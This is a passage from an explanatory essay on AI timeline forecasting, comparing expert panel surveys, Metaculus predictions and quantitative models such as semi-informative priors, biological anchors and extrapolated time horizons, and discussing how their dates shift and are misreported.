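The Forecasting Research Institute's next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), avoids that problem by questioning the same people repeatedly for three years, as its *Introducing LEAP* explains. Only some of the experts build AI. The 277 who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy research organisations. Another 58 superforecasters and about a thousand members of the public also answered. In the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote 460,000 words explaining their answers, so they probably thought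 harder than researchers who spend 15 minutes on a questionnaire.

Sarma and colleagues expect repeated questioning to help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. Nine months after the first round, the panel again rated how important AI would be by 2040, using the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. New recruits therefore can't explain the rise, but it was small, and 74% of these respondents stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

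In the same round, held in April and May 2026, the institute asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a system on sale that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour it replaced. The panellists forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, when.

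The median expert gave an 80% chance of that agreement before 2100. If it happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

Readers who miss the condition that AGI arrives before 2100 will think the experts expect it sooner than they do. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and puts half of that chance by 2050, gives it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. The same multiplication gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional forecast passes 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. A footnote in the institute's article also describes a harder target, a system that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work. The detailed definition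 is safer to quote.

Sarma and colleagues mention an old suspicion that experts tend to place AGI about 15 to 25 years away, whenever they are asked. The panel's members chose 2050 when it was 24 years away, and the tournament's experts chose 2046 in 2022, also 24 years ahead. The two questions set different thresholds, so the matching gaps do not prove the suspicion right, but they are a reason not to treat either date as a precise estimate.

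### Metaculus

For each question, Metaculus publishes a *community prediction*, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It has two well-known questions about the first general AI, and each requires one system to pass several tests.

The easier question concerns "weakly general" AI, and Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* sets out the criteria. The system must pass a relatively easy Turing test, identify what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences, score as well as the top quarter of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. A "general" AI must pass an adversarial Turing test and do well on MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, and APPS, a set of programming problems. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated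 model car from instructions.

In late October 2026, the Metaculus community prediction for the arrival of weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, with half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. For general AI it was 8 November 2030, with half between March 2028 and October 2036. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second. A quarter of the probability for weakly general AI was therefore on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may think an existing system would qualify if someone ran all the tests, and others may have stopped updating their predictions.

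The Metaculus community expects general AI about twenty years earlier than the institute's panel expects AGI, at least partly because their definitions differ. According to Longterm Wiki, a system could pass every Metaculus test and still be unable to work independently enough to replace an employee. The panel's system must outperform strong professionals in law, accounting, management and every other desk job, at a limited price, and most of the panel must agree that it does. The forecasters also differ, but nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from that, because the two groups answered different questions. The groups still disagreed when they answered similar questions in October 2022. Metaculus's median for general AI was 2040, according to Hadshar, while the tournament's superforecasters put their four-test system at 2060.

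### Forecasts that events overtook

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened on four questions about AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
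| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the Olympiad result is scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84. Both are close to 1, the worst possible score. The logarithmic scores, 3.77 and 2.45, better reflect that the experts, though also badly wrong, had given the result nearly four times as much probability.

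Language models improved faster than nearly everyone expected, which probably pushed up all four results in the table. A forecaster who underestimated that progress was bound to miss several questions at once, so the table doesn't show four separate failures.

By contrast, the same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

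Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules had some advantages, since many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, though even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

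The newer panel has also underestimated AI. In its fourth round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledged that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The institute's 2026 survey asked for the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would report by the end of the year. Experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR credited a preview of Claude Mythos with 3 hours and 6 minutes, so very little further progress was needed in the remaining seven months to exceed both forecasts. The forecasts may still be hard to score, because METR did not trust its own figures for a stronger model that summer.

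Resolution criteria can also make the same progress look fast or slow. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) concerns the same Olympiad but requires the winning system to be open source. In November 2025, four months after AI had reached gold-medal standard, the question was still unresolved and the community's median forecast was August 2026. Depending on which question they used, journalists could have reported that AI had beaten the forecasts or had not yet met them.

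### Dates that moved later, then back

Between early 2025 and mid-2026, while benchmark results were running ahead of the panels, the Metaculus community pushed its dates for general AI back.

| Community prediction in | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
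| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The 2025 values come from successive copies of two Metaculus questions that a user named Anthony opened, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

If the chance of arrival is the same every year, the median date moves a year later for each year that passes without the event, even with no bad news. The median forecast put weakly general AI 22 months away in July 2025 and 25 months away a year later, so most of that delay was the passing of time. The date for general AI moved three years later between February 2025 and February 2026, which is more than the passing of time can explain. The community must have become more sceptical, or new members must have been more sceptical than the old ones. The number of forecasters grew over this period, and Metaculus,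 unlike the institute's panel, does not follow a fixed group.

Both dates then moved earlier within three months, by nearly a year for weakly general AI and nearly two years for general AI. This may be because OpenAI and Google released new leading models in September. By late October, the date for general AI was only seven months later than it had been in February 2025, so an article written that summer about lengthening timelines would already have been out of date.

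Neither question has resolved, so a change in the median does not mean the forecast failed. But a reader who relied on the median date in February 2026 would have planned for general AI in seven years, and eight months later the median on the same website was only four years away. The interval around the median would have been a better basis for planning.

### Questions nobody can score yet

Metaculus's question about general AI is due to close on 24 December 2199. Anyone who forecasts 2050 will wait decades for a score, and governments will have made most of their decisions about AI by then. A good record on short questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, may not show that someone can forecast twenty years ahead. Forecasters also get frequent feedback on short questions, which lets them correct their habits.

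The tournament's organisers tested whether short-run accuracy could settle the disagreement about long-term risks. They found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of those risks, so neither optimists nor pessimists have a clearly better record. The test was weak because it used only 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events. The next group of questions resolves in 2030 and includes the Bostrom question, to which superforecasters gave a 1% probability and the AI experts 9%.

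Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock foresaw much of this difficulty in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). They concede that accuracy may fall quickly towards chance as forecasters look further ahead. They expect people who revise their short-range beliefs promptly to be the most useful, and they propose two ways to give forecasters earlier feedback.

The first is to find early indicators, events whose outcomes will be known soon and that bear on the distant outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance by 2045. She also gives a 20% chance that AI will run a small company unaided by 2030, and says she would raise her AGI forecast to 60% if it does and lower it to 10% if it does not. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. She would learn a lot from the answer in 2030, whereas an indicator that would move her forecast only to 21% or 19% is not worth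 watching. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters used this kind of reasoning in interviews to produce 75 questions about AI risk.

An indicator still can't show whether the forecaster was right to connect it with the outcome. If AI runs the company, the organisers can score her 20% forecast for that event, but her jump to 60% for AGI remains an untested judgement. Two experts may see the same indicator come true and draw opposite conclusions, as people did when models passed tests they had once considered signs of general intelligence.

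The second proposal, *reciprocal scoring*, rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. The organisers divide skilled forecasters at random into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The organisers can then score a forecast about 2050 within days. If everyone makes an honest effort, each team's best strategy is to work out the truth and assume that the other team will do the same. Karger and colleagues say that on short-run questions, where they can check forecasts against outcomes, forecasters who score well by this measure also tend to be accurate.

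That agreement is reassuring only for questions where it can be checked. On questions about the distant future, all the teams may share a mistake, and reciprocal scoring would reward them for it. It also penalises forecasters for using knowledge the others lack. A forecaster who believes the chance is 40%, but expects the other team to say 5%, does best by answering 5%. Karger and colleagues recognise that teams could collude or guess lazily, and propose rules to prevent this, but even with those rules the forecasts can't be checked against outcomes that haven't happened yet.

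A related method is to let a later panel decide what happened. The institute's AGI question, for example, resolves when most panellists agree that AGI exists. Forecasters then have to predict the panel's opinion, and titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows how far this can differ from predicting the event. Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 23% chance. She thinks the panel would recognise it 90% of the time if it happened, and would wrongly report it 20% of the time if it did not. She should answer 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%.

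The blogger raised this about another question, which asked whether progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. That question was more confusing because panellists had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each answer, but the institute's report presented the results as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording but defended the method, because it wanted questions it could score and trusted the panel's collective judgement more than any single member's. For example, if a panellist will call progress rapid no matter what happens, their forecast of their colleagues' answers is more useful than their own opinion.

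titotal replies that one number cannot separate the two. Somebody who answers 50% may think the event is as likely as not and the panel reliable, or may think the panel will answer at random. The suggested solution is to ask panellists first what they believe will happen, although nobody may ever be able to score that answer, and then separately what they expect the panel to say.

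## Models that compute a date

Unlike a panellist, who can explain a forecast in as little detail as she likes, a modeller has to write down every step, so that anyone who repeats the arithmetic gets the same date. In most of these models, the modeller chooses a quantity that has been growing, such as the computing power used to train AI systems, and a threshold that she thinks would be enough for transformative AI. The forecast date is when the quantity reaches the threshold. Since she knows neither the growth rate nor the threshold exactly, she gives each a range. A computer draws one value from each range, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this thousands of times. If 3,000 of 10,000 draws give a date before 2030, the model's probability of arrival before 2030 is 30%.

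The arithmetic is usually easy. People argue about the threshold, the ranges and the shape of the growth.

### Counting the years without success

The simplest model uses only one fact about AI, that nobody has built AGI yet. It applies a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for a different problem. Suppose someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of *N* days so far. Laplace assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day, and that before the first day every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The probability of another sunrise is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2).

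Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI by treating each year of research as a trial that failed. After *n* failures, the chance that the next year also fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the chance for the year after that is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. When we multiply *m* of these fractions, nearly everything cancels and leaves (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is therefore

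*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Researchers usually date the field from a workshop at Dartmouth in 1956, which makes 70 years of failure by the end of 2026. The chance of AGI in the next ten years is then 10/81, or 12%. Someone who counts from 2012, when the neural networks behind current AI began to beat other methods, has only 14 years of failure and gets 10/25, or 40%. The two calculations differ only in when we think serious attempts began.

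Davidson used this rule to estimate a 20% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036, but rejected it because in 1956 it would have given the new field a 50% chance of building AGI in its first year and 91% in its first ten. He replaced the 50% with a much smaller first-year chance, 1/*X*. In his preferred version, the formula becomes *m*/(*n* + *m* + *X* − 1), which gives about even odds of success in the first *X* years. To choose *X*, he compared AGI with broader classes, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He favoured a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100. With 1/300, the probability of AGI by 2036 falls to 4%.

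He also tried counting something other than years. If each trial is a fixed percentage increase in total research effort, or in the computing behind the largest systems, many more trials fit into the same period because both were growing fast. His probabilities of AGI by 2036 were:

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
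| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Finally, he combined the versions, with 10% of the starting weight on AGI being impossible, and arrived at a central estimate of 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. He acknowledged that he set the weights by intuition.

A reader who commented on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the report, thought it made no sense to give a "first trial" its own probability, and called the result useless. AI research isn't a series of coin tosses, but Davidson had already argued that it doesn't have to be. The formula amounts to a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take, and we can judge that distribution directly without believing in the trials. That answers the complaint about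 realism, but we still have to defend *X*, and history offers only loose comparisons for it.

Nobody can check the 8% estimate until 2036, but we can rerun the calculation. With calendar years as trials and a first-year chance of 1/300, six more years without AGI lower the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%. Those years count only as failures, even though they brought ChatGPT and reasoning models. Davidson intended this. He was asking what someone isolated since 1956 should believe if they had received only annual figures on research inputs and the news that AGI had not arrived, and he expected readers to adjust for whatever else they knew. Forecasters who use that other evidence now give far higher probabilities. The Metaculus community's median date, for example, is November 2030. The most lasting point in Davidson's report is probably that decades of failure are weak evidence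 against AGI arriving soon. To get below about 5% by 2036, someone would have had to expect in 1956 that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Measuring computers against brains

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and when somebody could afford it. Longterm Wiki's *Biological Anchors* describes the report as one of the most cited formal attempts at a timeline and credits it with shaping the funding decisions of donors worried about AI.

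The anchors are estimates of how much computation it took for intelligence to develop in nature. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a common guess, it performs 10^24 in its first 32 years. Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10^41. She spread her probability over these figures and several in between, then projected the price of computing, the efficiency of training methods and the money developers would spend.

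The extremes differ by a factor of 10^17, which looks like complete ignorance. But if the computing used in training grows fourfold a year, a developer crosses that gap in 28 years. Exponential growth turns enormous disagreements about the threshold into disagreements of a few decades, and this is largely why such models can produce a usable date at all. (Nobody could really sustain that growth for 28 years, because the bill would exceed the world economy, so the later dates in a model like this stretch out further.)

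Cotra's median in 2020 was about 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040. By outside estimates, GPT-4's training took well over 10^24 operations, so a human lifetime's computation was not enough with the methods of the time. Cotra had never taken that figure at face value, because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than children. She now works at METR and is far more worried about the near term. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She also said that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

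### Extending the time horizon

Once METR began measuring time horizons, modellers could extrapolate something closer to work itself. In May 2026 METR credited Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours. If we start from 16 hours and set the threshold at 2,000 hours, roughly what one person works in a year, the horizon has to grow 125-fold, or almost exactly seven doublings. If we think a year-long task is too easy a threshold and require three work-years, it has to grow by 8.6 doublings.

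| Doubling time | One work-year | Three work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | February 2028 | July 2028 |
| 4 months | September 2028 | March 2029 |
| 7 months | June 2030 | May 2031 |

Tripling the threshold delays the computed date by 5 to 11 months. Lengthening the doubling time from three months to seven delays it by more than two years, and METR has measured rates close to both over different periods.

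Even a large error in the starting point changes the date fairly little. If our 16 hours were 33 times too long, the gap Naam found at OpenAI, we would need five more doublings, and the date in the middle row would move from September 2028 to May 2030. Naam concedes that exponential growth soon closes such gaps, since even a hundredfold error is only seven doublings. The slower growth he found on real tasks is a bigger problem, because it would make the doubling time wrong too.

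### A curve that bends upwards

All of these dates assume that every doubling takes as long as the last. The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in 2025 also allowed for *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling is quicker than the one before. One argument for this is that someone who can carry out a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year project, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require many. The doublings METR measures have also become quicker since 2024, although a single change of pace would produce similar data.

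Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The time needed to reach one work-year is then:

| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 28 months | 21 months |
| 1 second | 91 months | 36 months |

An AI system that could do only one-second tasks would be more than five years behind under constant doubling, but only 15 months behind under the bending curve. Under the bending curve, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4/0.1, or 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in 40 months wherever it starts.

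titotal (2025) objected to this sort of behaviour in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal, a computational physicist, analysed the model's code, which was only about 300 lines long, and argued that AI 2027's case for a superexponential curve was conceptually flawed, that the curve it labelled exponential was not really exponential, and that the graphs it showed the public were not justified. If the shape of the curve largely determines the date, the careful-looking ranges for everything else give a false impression of how much evidence supports the forecast. titotal's general complaint was that people were making life decisions based on a shoddy toy model.

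Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, had checked the critique for errors before it was published and had released an improved version of the model that month. titotal thought most of the objections still applied. Lifland agreed that the model was imperfect but considered it the "least bad" one available, and he argued that publishing it let people see where the estimates came from and criticise them. Other defenders asked which less shoddy model they should use instead.

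Being "least bad" is a reason to prefer one model to its rivals, but a reader may reasonably give none of them much weight. Openness is a better argument for a published model, because readers can change its assumptions in a way they can't with a hunch. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another forecaster describes how they had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero in the published code, because it looked suspicious. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, found the critique useful but thought it demanded too close a fit to past data in several places.

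The model gave a date of December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he suspected the model had mistakes he couldn't identify. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked more accurate.

### Three ways to date an automated coder

By then Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project had built a new model. Its first milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI system good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for reaching this milestone was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

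The reasons for the change included a shorter doubling time for the time horizon (4 to 4.5 months, down from 5.5) and a lower threshold (one work-year, down from three). In the small model above, these two changes contribute equally and together bring the date forward by about 17 months, close to the year and a half by which Kokotajlo's median moved. The full model has many more parts, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that much of the movement came from a change of mind about which threshold mattered.

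The threshold was a guess. The modellers admitted in August that they did not know what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch's index. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

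An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date in the spring of 2028. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4, and their answers suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which gives the spring of 2027. If the true uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest possible value, and the excess doubled every five months, the date would be the spring of 2030.

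A reader of the August post asked how a speed-up could show that a company no longer needs programmers, since a tool that multiplies programmers' work produces nothing without them. The full model partly addresses this objection by tracking the share of coding tasks that AI can do alone. But how long it takes to automate coding fully then depends on how hard the last few tasks turn out to be, and today's speed-up is weak evidence of that.

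All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but weaker than agreement between three independent forecasts would be. The same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. The methods also share the rest of the model, including its projections of computing and labour.

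In November the dates moved much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's report on Anthropic that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their August model had put the probability of that much acceleration by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up that year, of only 1.15 to 1.3.

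The new forecasts are for the arrival of a *superhuman AI researcher*, meaning AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. In the update, every author expected it in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would follow before 2028.

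They used several methods to reach 2027. Extending Anthropic's recent pace in a straight line gave July or September. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gave late 2027, and extrapolating staff's own estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. Davidson, whose 2021 report had put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8%, contributed a toy model in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

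The authors also filtered the August model, keeping only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. The median date in those histories was February 2027, three months after they published. Requiring the histories to also match a smaller speed-up in May made the dates later, because the histories then implied slower growth. They tried to work out what the August model had got wrong but could not reach a firm conclusion.

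In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the forecasts moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He finds it odd that people reacted so strongly to a few points on Anthropic's graph when the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months.

### What the simulation leaves out

Suppose we turn the table of time horizons into a simulation by drawing 10,000 doubling times between three and seven months and setting the threshold at one work-year. Every date falls between February 2028 and June 2030, so the simulation gives a 100% chance of arrival by the end of June 2030. That certainty is unwarranted because nothing in the model can represent other possibilities, such as investors withdrawing their money or a system with a 2,000-hour horizon being unable to do a year's work in a real office.

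The spread of the dates reflects uncertainty about the model's inputs, assuming its structure is right. It leaves out uncertainty about the structure, because every draw uses the same one. If the threshold is wrong, all 10,000 dates share the mistake, and more draws won't correct it.

A modeller can include a doubtful assumption in the simulation, for example by having half the draws follow a straight line and half an upward curve. But she has to use judgement to adjust the result for assumptions nobody has thought of. Brendan Halstead did this in August, when he lowered the model's probability of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035, because he thought the model was too confident. The AI Futures Project doesn't give a formula for this adjustment. But someone who was 75% confident in the model, and otherwise expected a 30% chance by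 2030 and 50% by 2035, would get the same answers, since 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% is 60% and 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% is 80%.

A large surprise should also change how much we trust a model. Suppose that in August someone had 90% confidence in the AI Futures Project's model, which gave the November acceleration a 4% chance, and 10% in a rival model that gave it a 40% chance. After METR's report, the ratio of their weights is 0.9 × 4% to 0.1 × 40%, or 3.6 to 4, so confidence in the AI Futures Project's model falls from 90% to 47%. Filtering that model's simulations leaves out this update, because it keeps the model's structure and attributes the whole surprise to unusual inputs. The surprise may also be smaller than it looks, since METR's own estimate of the acceleration was very uncertain.

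*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions one step in the model, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI system that outperforms experts in nearly every field. The model treats this step as one more research milestone. Many people with long timelines think it will be slow because it depends on gathering data from work outside AI research. METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research, so its report can support an earlier date for an automated researcher but is not evidence about how long the next step will take. Tadepalli finds the data bottleneck plausible but is undecided. A reader who expects it can accept every figure in METR's report and still put expert-level AI in law or medicine many years later than the November forecasts do.

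## What a wide distribution says, and how it gets lost in a single year

In his Forethought essay, published before METR's report, Toby Ord argues that most people should have *broad* timelines, which spread the probability over decades, rather than short or long ones. He also thinks they should stop quoting a single year. By his argument, a reader who accepts METR's figures on Anthropic but also finds Tadepalli's data bottleneck plausible should not choose between 2027 and some much later date.

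### Why disagreement should widen a forecast

Ord starts from the fact that informed people have kept disagreeing as evidence came in. In early 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Neither camp is simply ignoring the evidence. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that people who call their timelines "long" used to mean more than thirty years and now often mean ten or twenty.

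The people who disagree also know different things. Ord mentions economists who have studied earlier waves of automation, and psychologists, in 80,000 Hours' interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026. When two equally well-informed people disagree, each should expect the other to have the better view about half the time. Anyone who gives a narrow forecast therefore needs a reason to think that nearly everyone whose estimate falls outside it is wrong.

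His other premise is that many forecasters already have wide distributions of their own. Kokotajlo is famous for short timelines, but his curve and Ord's look like this:

| | Kokotajlo | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| What arrives | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that is doubling the rate of progress |
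| 10% chance by | 2027 | 3 years from the time of writing |
| 50% chance by | 2030 | 2038 |
| 90% chance by | some time after 2050 | 100 years from the time of writing |

Some of the eight-year gap between the medians must come from the different thresholds, since Ord is forecasting a larger change. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra also forecast the same threshold, the replacement of 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the three curves had the same shape and overlapped a good deal. Since then, Kokotajlo's curve has moved later and Erdil's earlier.

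Either premise could justify a wide forecast without the other. Suppose two forecasters have simple symmetrical curves with averages *d* years apart, and each curve has a standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from the average) of *s* years. A reader who gives weight *w* to one of them and 1 − *w* to the other ends up with a combined curve whose standard deviation is

√(*s*² + *w*(1 − *w*)*d*²)

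The *s*² term comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty, and the rest comes from their disagreement. If *s* is 5 years and *d* is 20, equal weights give a standard deviation of 11.2 years. If the reader trusts one forecaster four times as much as the other, the standard deviation only falls to 9.4. She would have to be 97% sure which of them is right to bring it down to 6. So Ord's argument doesn't require her to trust the forecasters equally, as long as she can't almost entirely dismiss one of them.

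The calculation assumes that Amodei and Erdil are forecasting the same thing. If Amodei's date is for a brilliant system in a data centre and Erdil's is for the automation of every remote job, both could be right, and averaging their dates would widen the distribution only because they define their terms differently. Ord himself lists this confusion among the common mistakes in discussing timelines.

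One reader of the essay, who had thought about timelines in detail, gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Taking other experts' views into account didn't change this forecast much. It made the curve a bit wider and the median somewhat later. The reader preferred to publish the numbers from before that adjustment. This is sensible, because if everyone averaged their forecasts with everyone else's before publishing, the disagreement would shrink without anyone having learned anything about AI.

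Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, doubts that forecasters put much thought into the long tails of their distributions. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have spent far more time modelling rapid progress than slow progress, so the part of their curve after 2040 may reflect little more than a sense that transformative AI could take longer. I find this the most damaging objection to the second premise, but it hardly weakens the first.

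 Someone who adds a vague tail out of modesty has still not produced independent evidence that AI might take until 2060.

Wiblin also asks what the tail contains. A forecaster may think the technology will be too difficult before 2050, or may be allowing for a war or a treaty that stops people from building it. Ord complains that many forecasters estimate when AI *could* arrive if development continued as usual, but most planners need to know when it *will* arrive. If the technology has a 70% chance of being feasible by 2040, and there is a 10% chance that governments successfully ban it until then, the chance of arrival is 63%. A forecaster who predicts only what could happen can also blame any missed prediction on a ban. Wiblin defends feasibility forecasts as a useful deadline, because societies have to decide whether to go ahead before the technology is ready.

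### How people with the same curve can sound opposed

In the invented forecast from the opening section, transformative AI had a 26.5% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 50% chance by the end of 2034. A smooth continuation of that curve gives 69% by the end of 2040. Two people could describe this curve accurately and still seem to disagree. Someone worried about catastrophe could say that the world may be transformed within four years, while an economist could say that transformative AI is more likely to arrive after 2040 (31%) than before 2031 (26.5%).

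Ord thinks much of the public disagreement comes from people emphasizing different parts of the probability distribution. People who want society to prepare talk about the early part because an early arrival would matter so much, even if it is improbable. More conservative speakers talk about where most of the probability lies. Both statements are true under Ord's own distribution.

A forecast can also change while its median stays the same. By July, Ord reported that Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival within nine months, a 50% chance within about four years and a 90% chance within 14. The median was still around 2030, but the upper end of the interval had moved from after 2050 to 2040. (Ord didn't specify the milestone in the interview, so the comparison is rough.) By November, Kokotajlo and his colleagues had moved their dates much further.

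Newspapers have made the opposite mistake and reported too large a change. After the new model came out, the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared its old most likely year with a new forecast based on medians. They had also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that came from Lifland's settings. In the invented forecast, the most likely year is 2029 and the median is 2034, so a reporter who made the same comparison could announce a five-year delay even though the forecast hadn't changed. The forecasters accepted some responsibility because they had not displayed their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently.

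### When the year passes and nothing happens

Suppose 2034 ends without transformative AI. The forecaster had given that outcome a 50% chance, so it hardly refutes the forecast. But the half of the probability that lay on the years up to 2034 has to go somewhere, and if the forecaster has learned nothing else, it goes to the later years in proportion to what they already had. If *F* is the old cumulative probability for some later year, the new one is

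(*F* − 50%) / (100% − 50%)

| By the end of | Forecast made in 2026 | Same forecast after an uneventful 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 50% | 0% |
| 2040 | 69% | 38% |
| 2044 | 75% | 50% |
| 2050 | 81% | 62% |
| 2070 | 90% | 80% |

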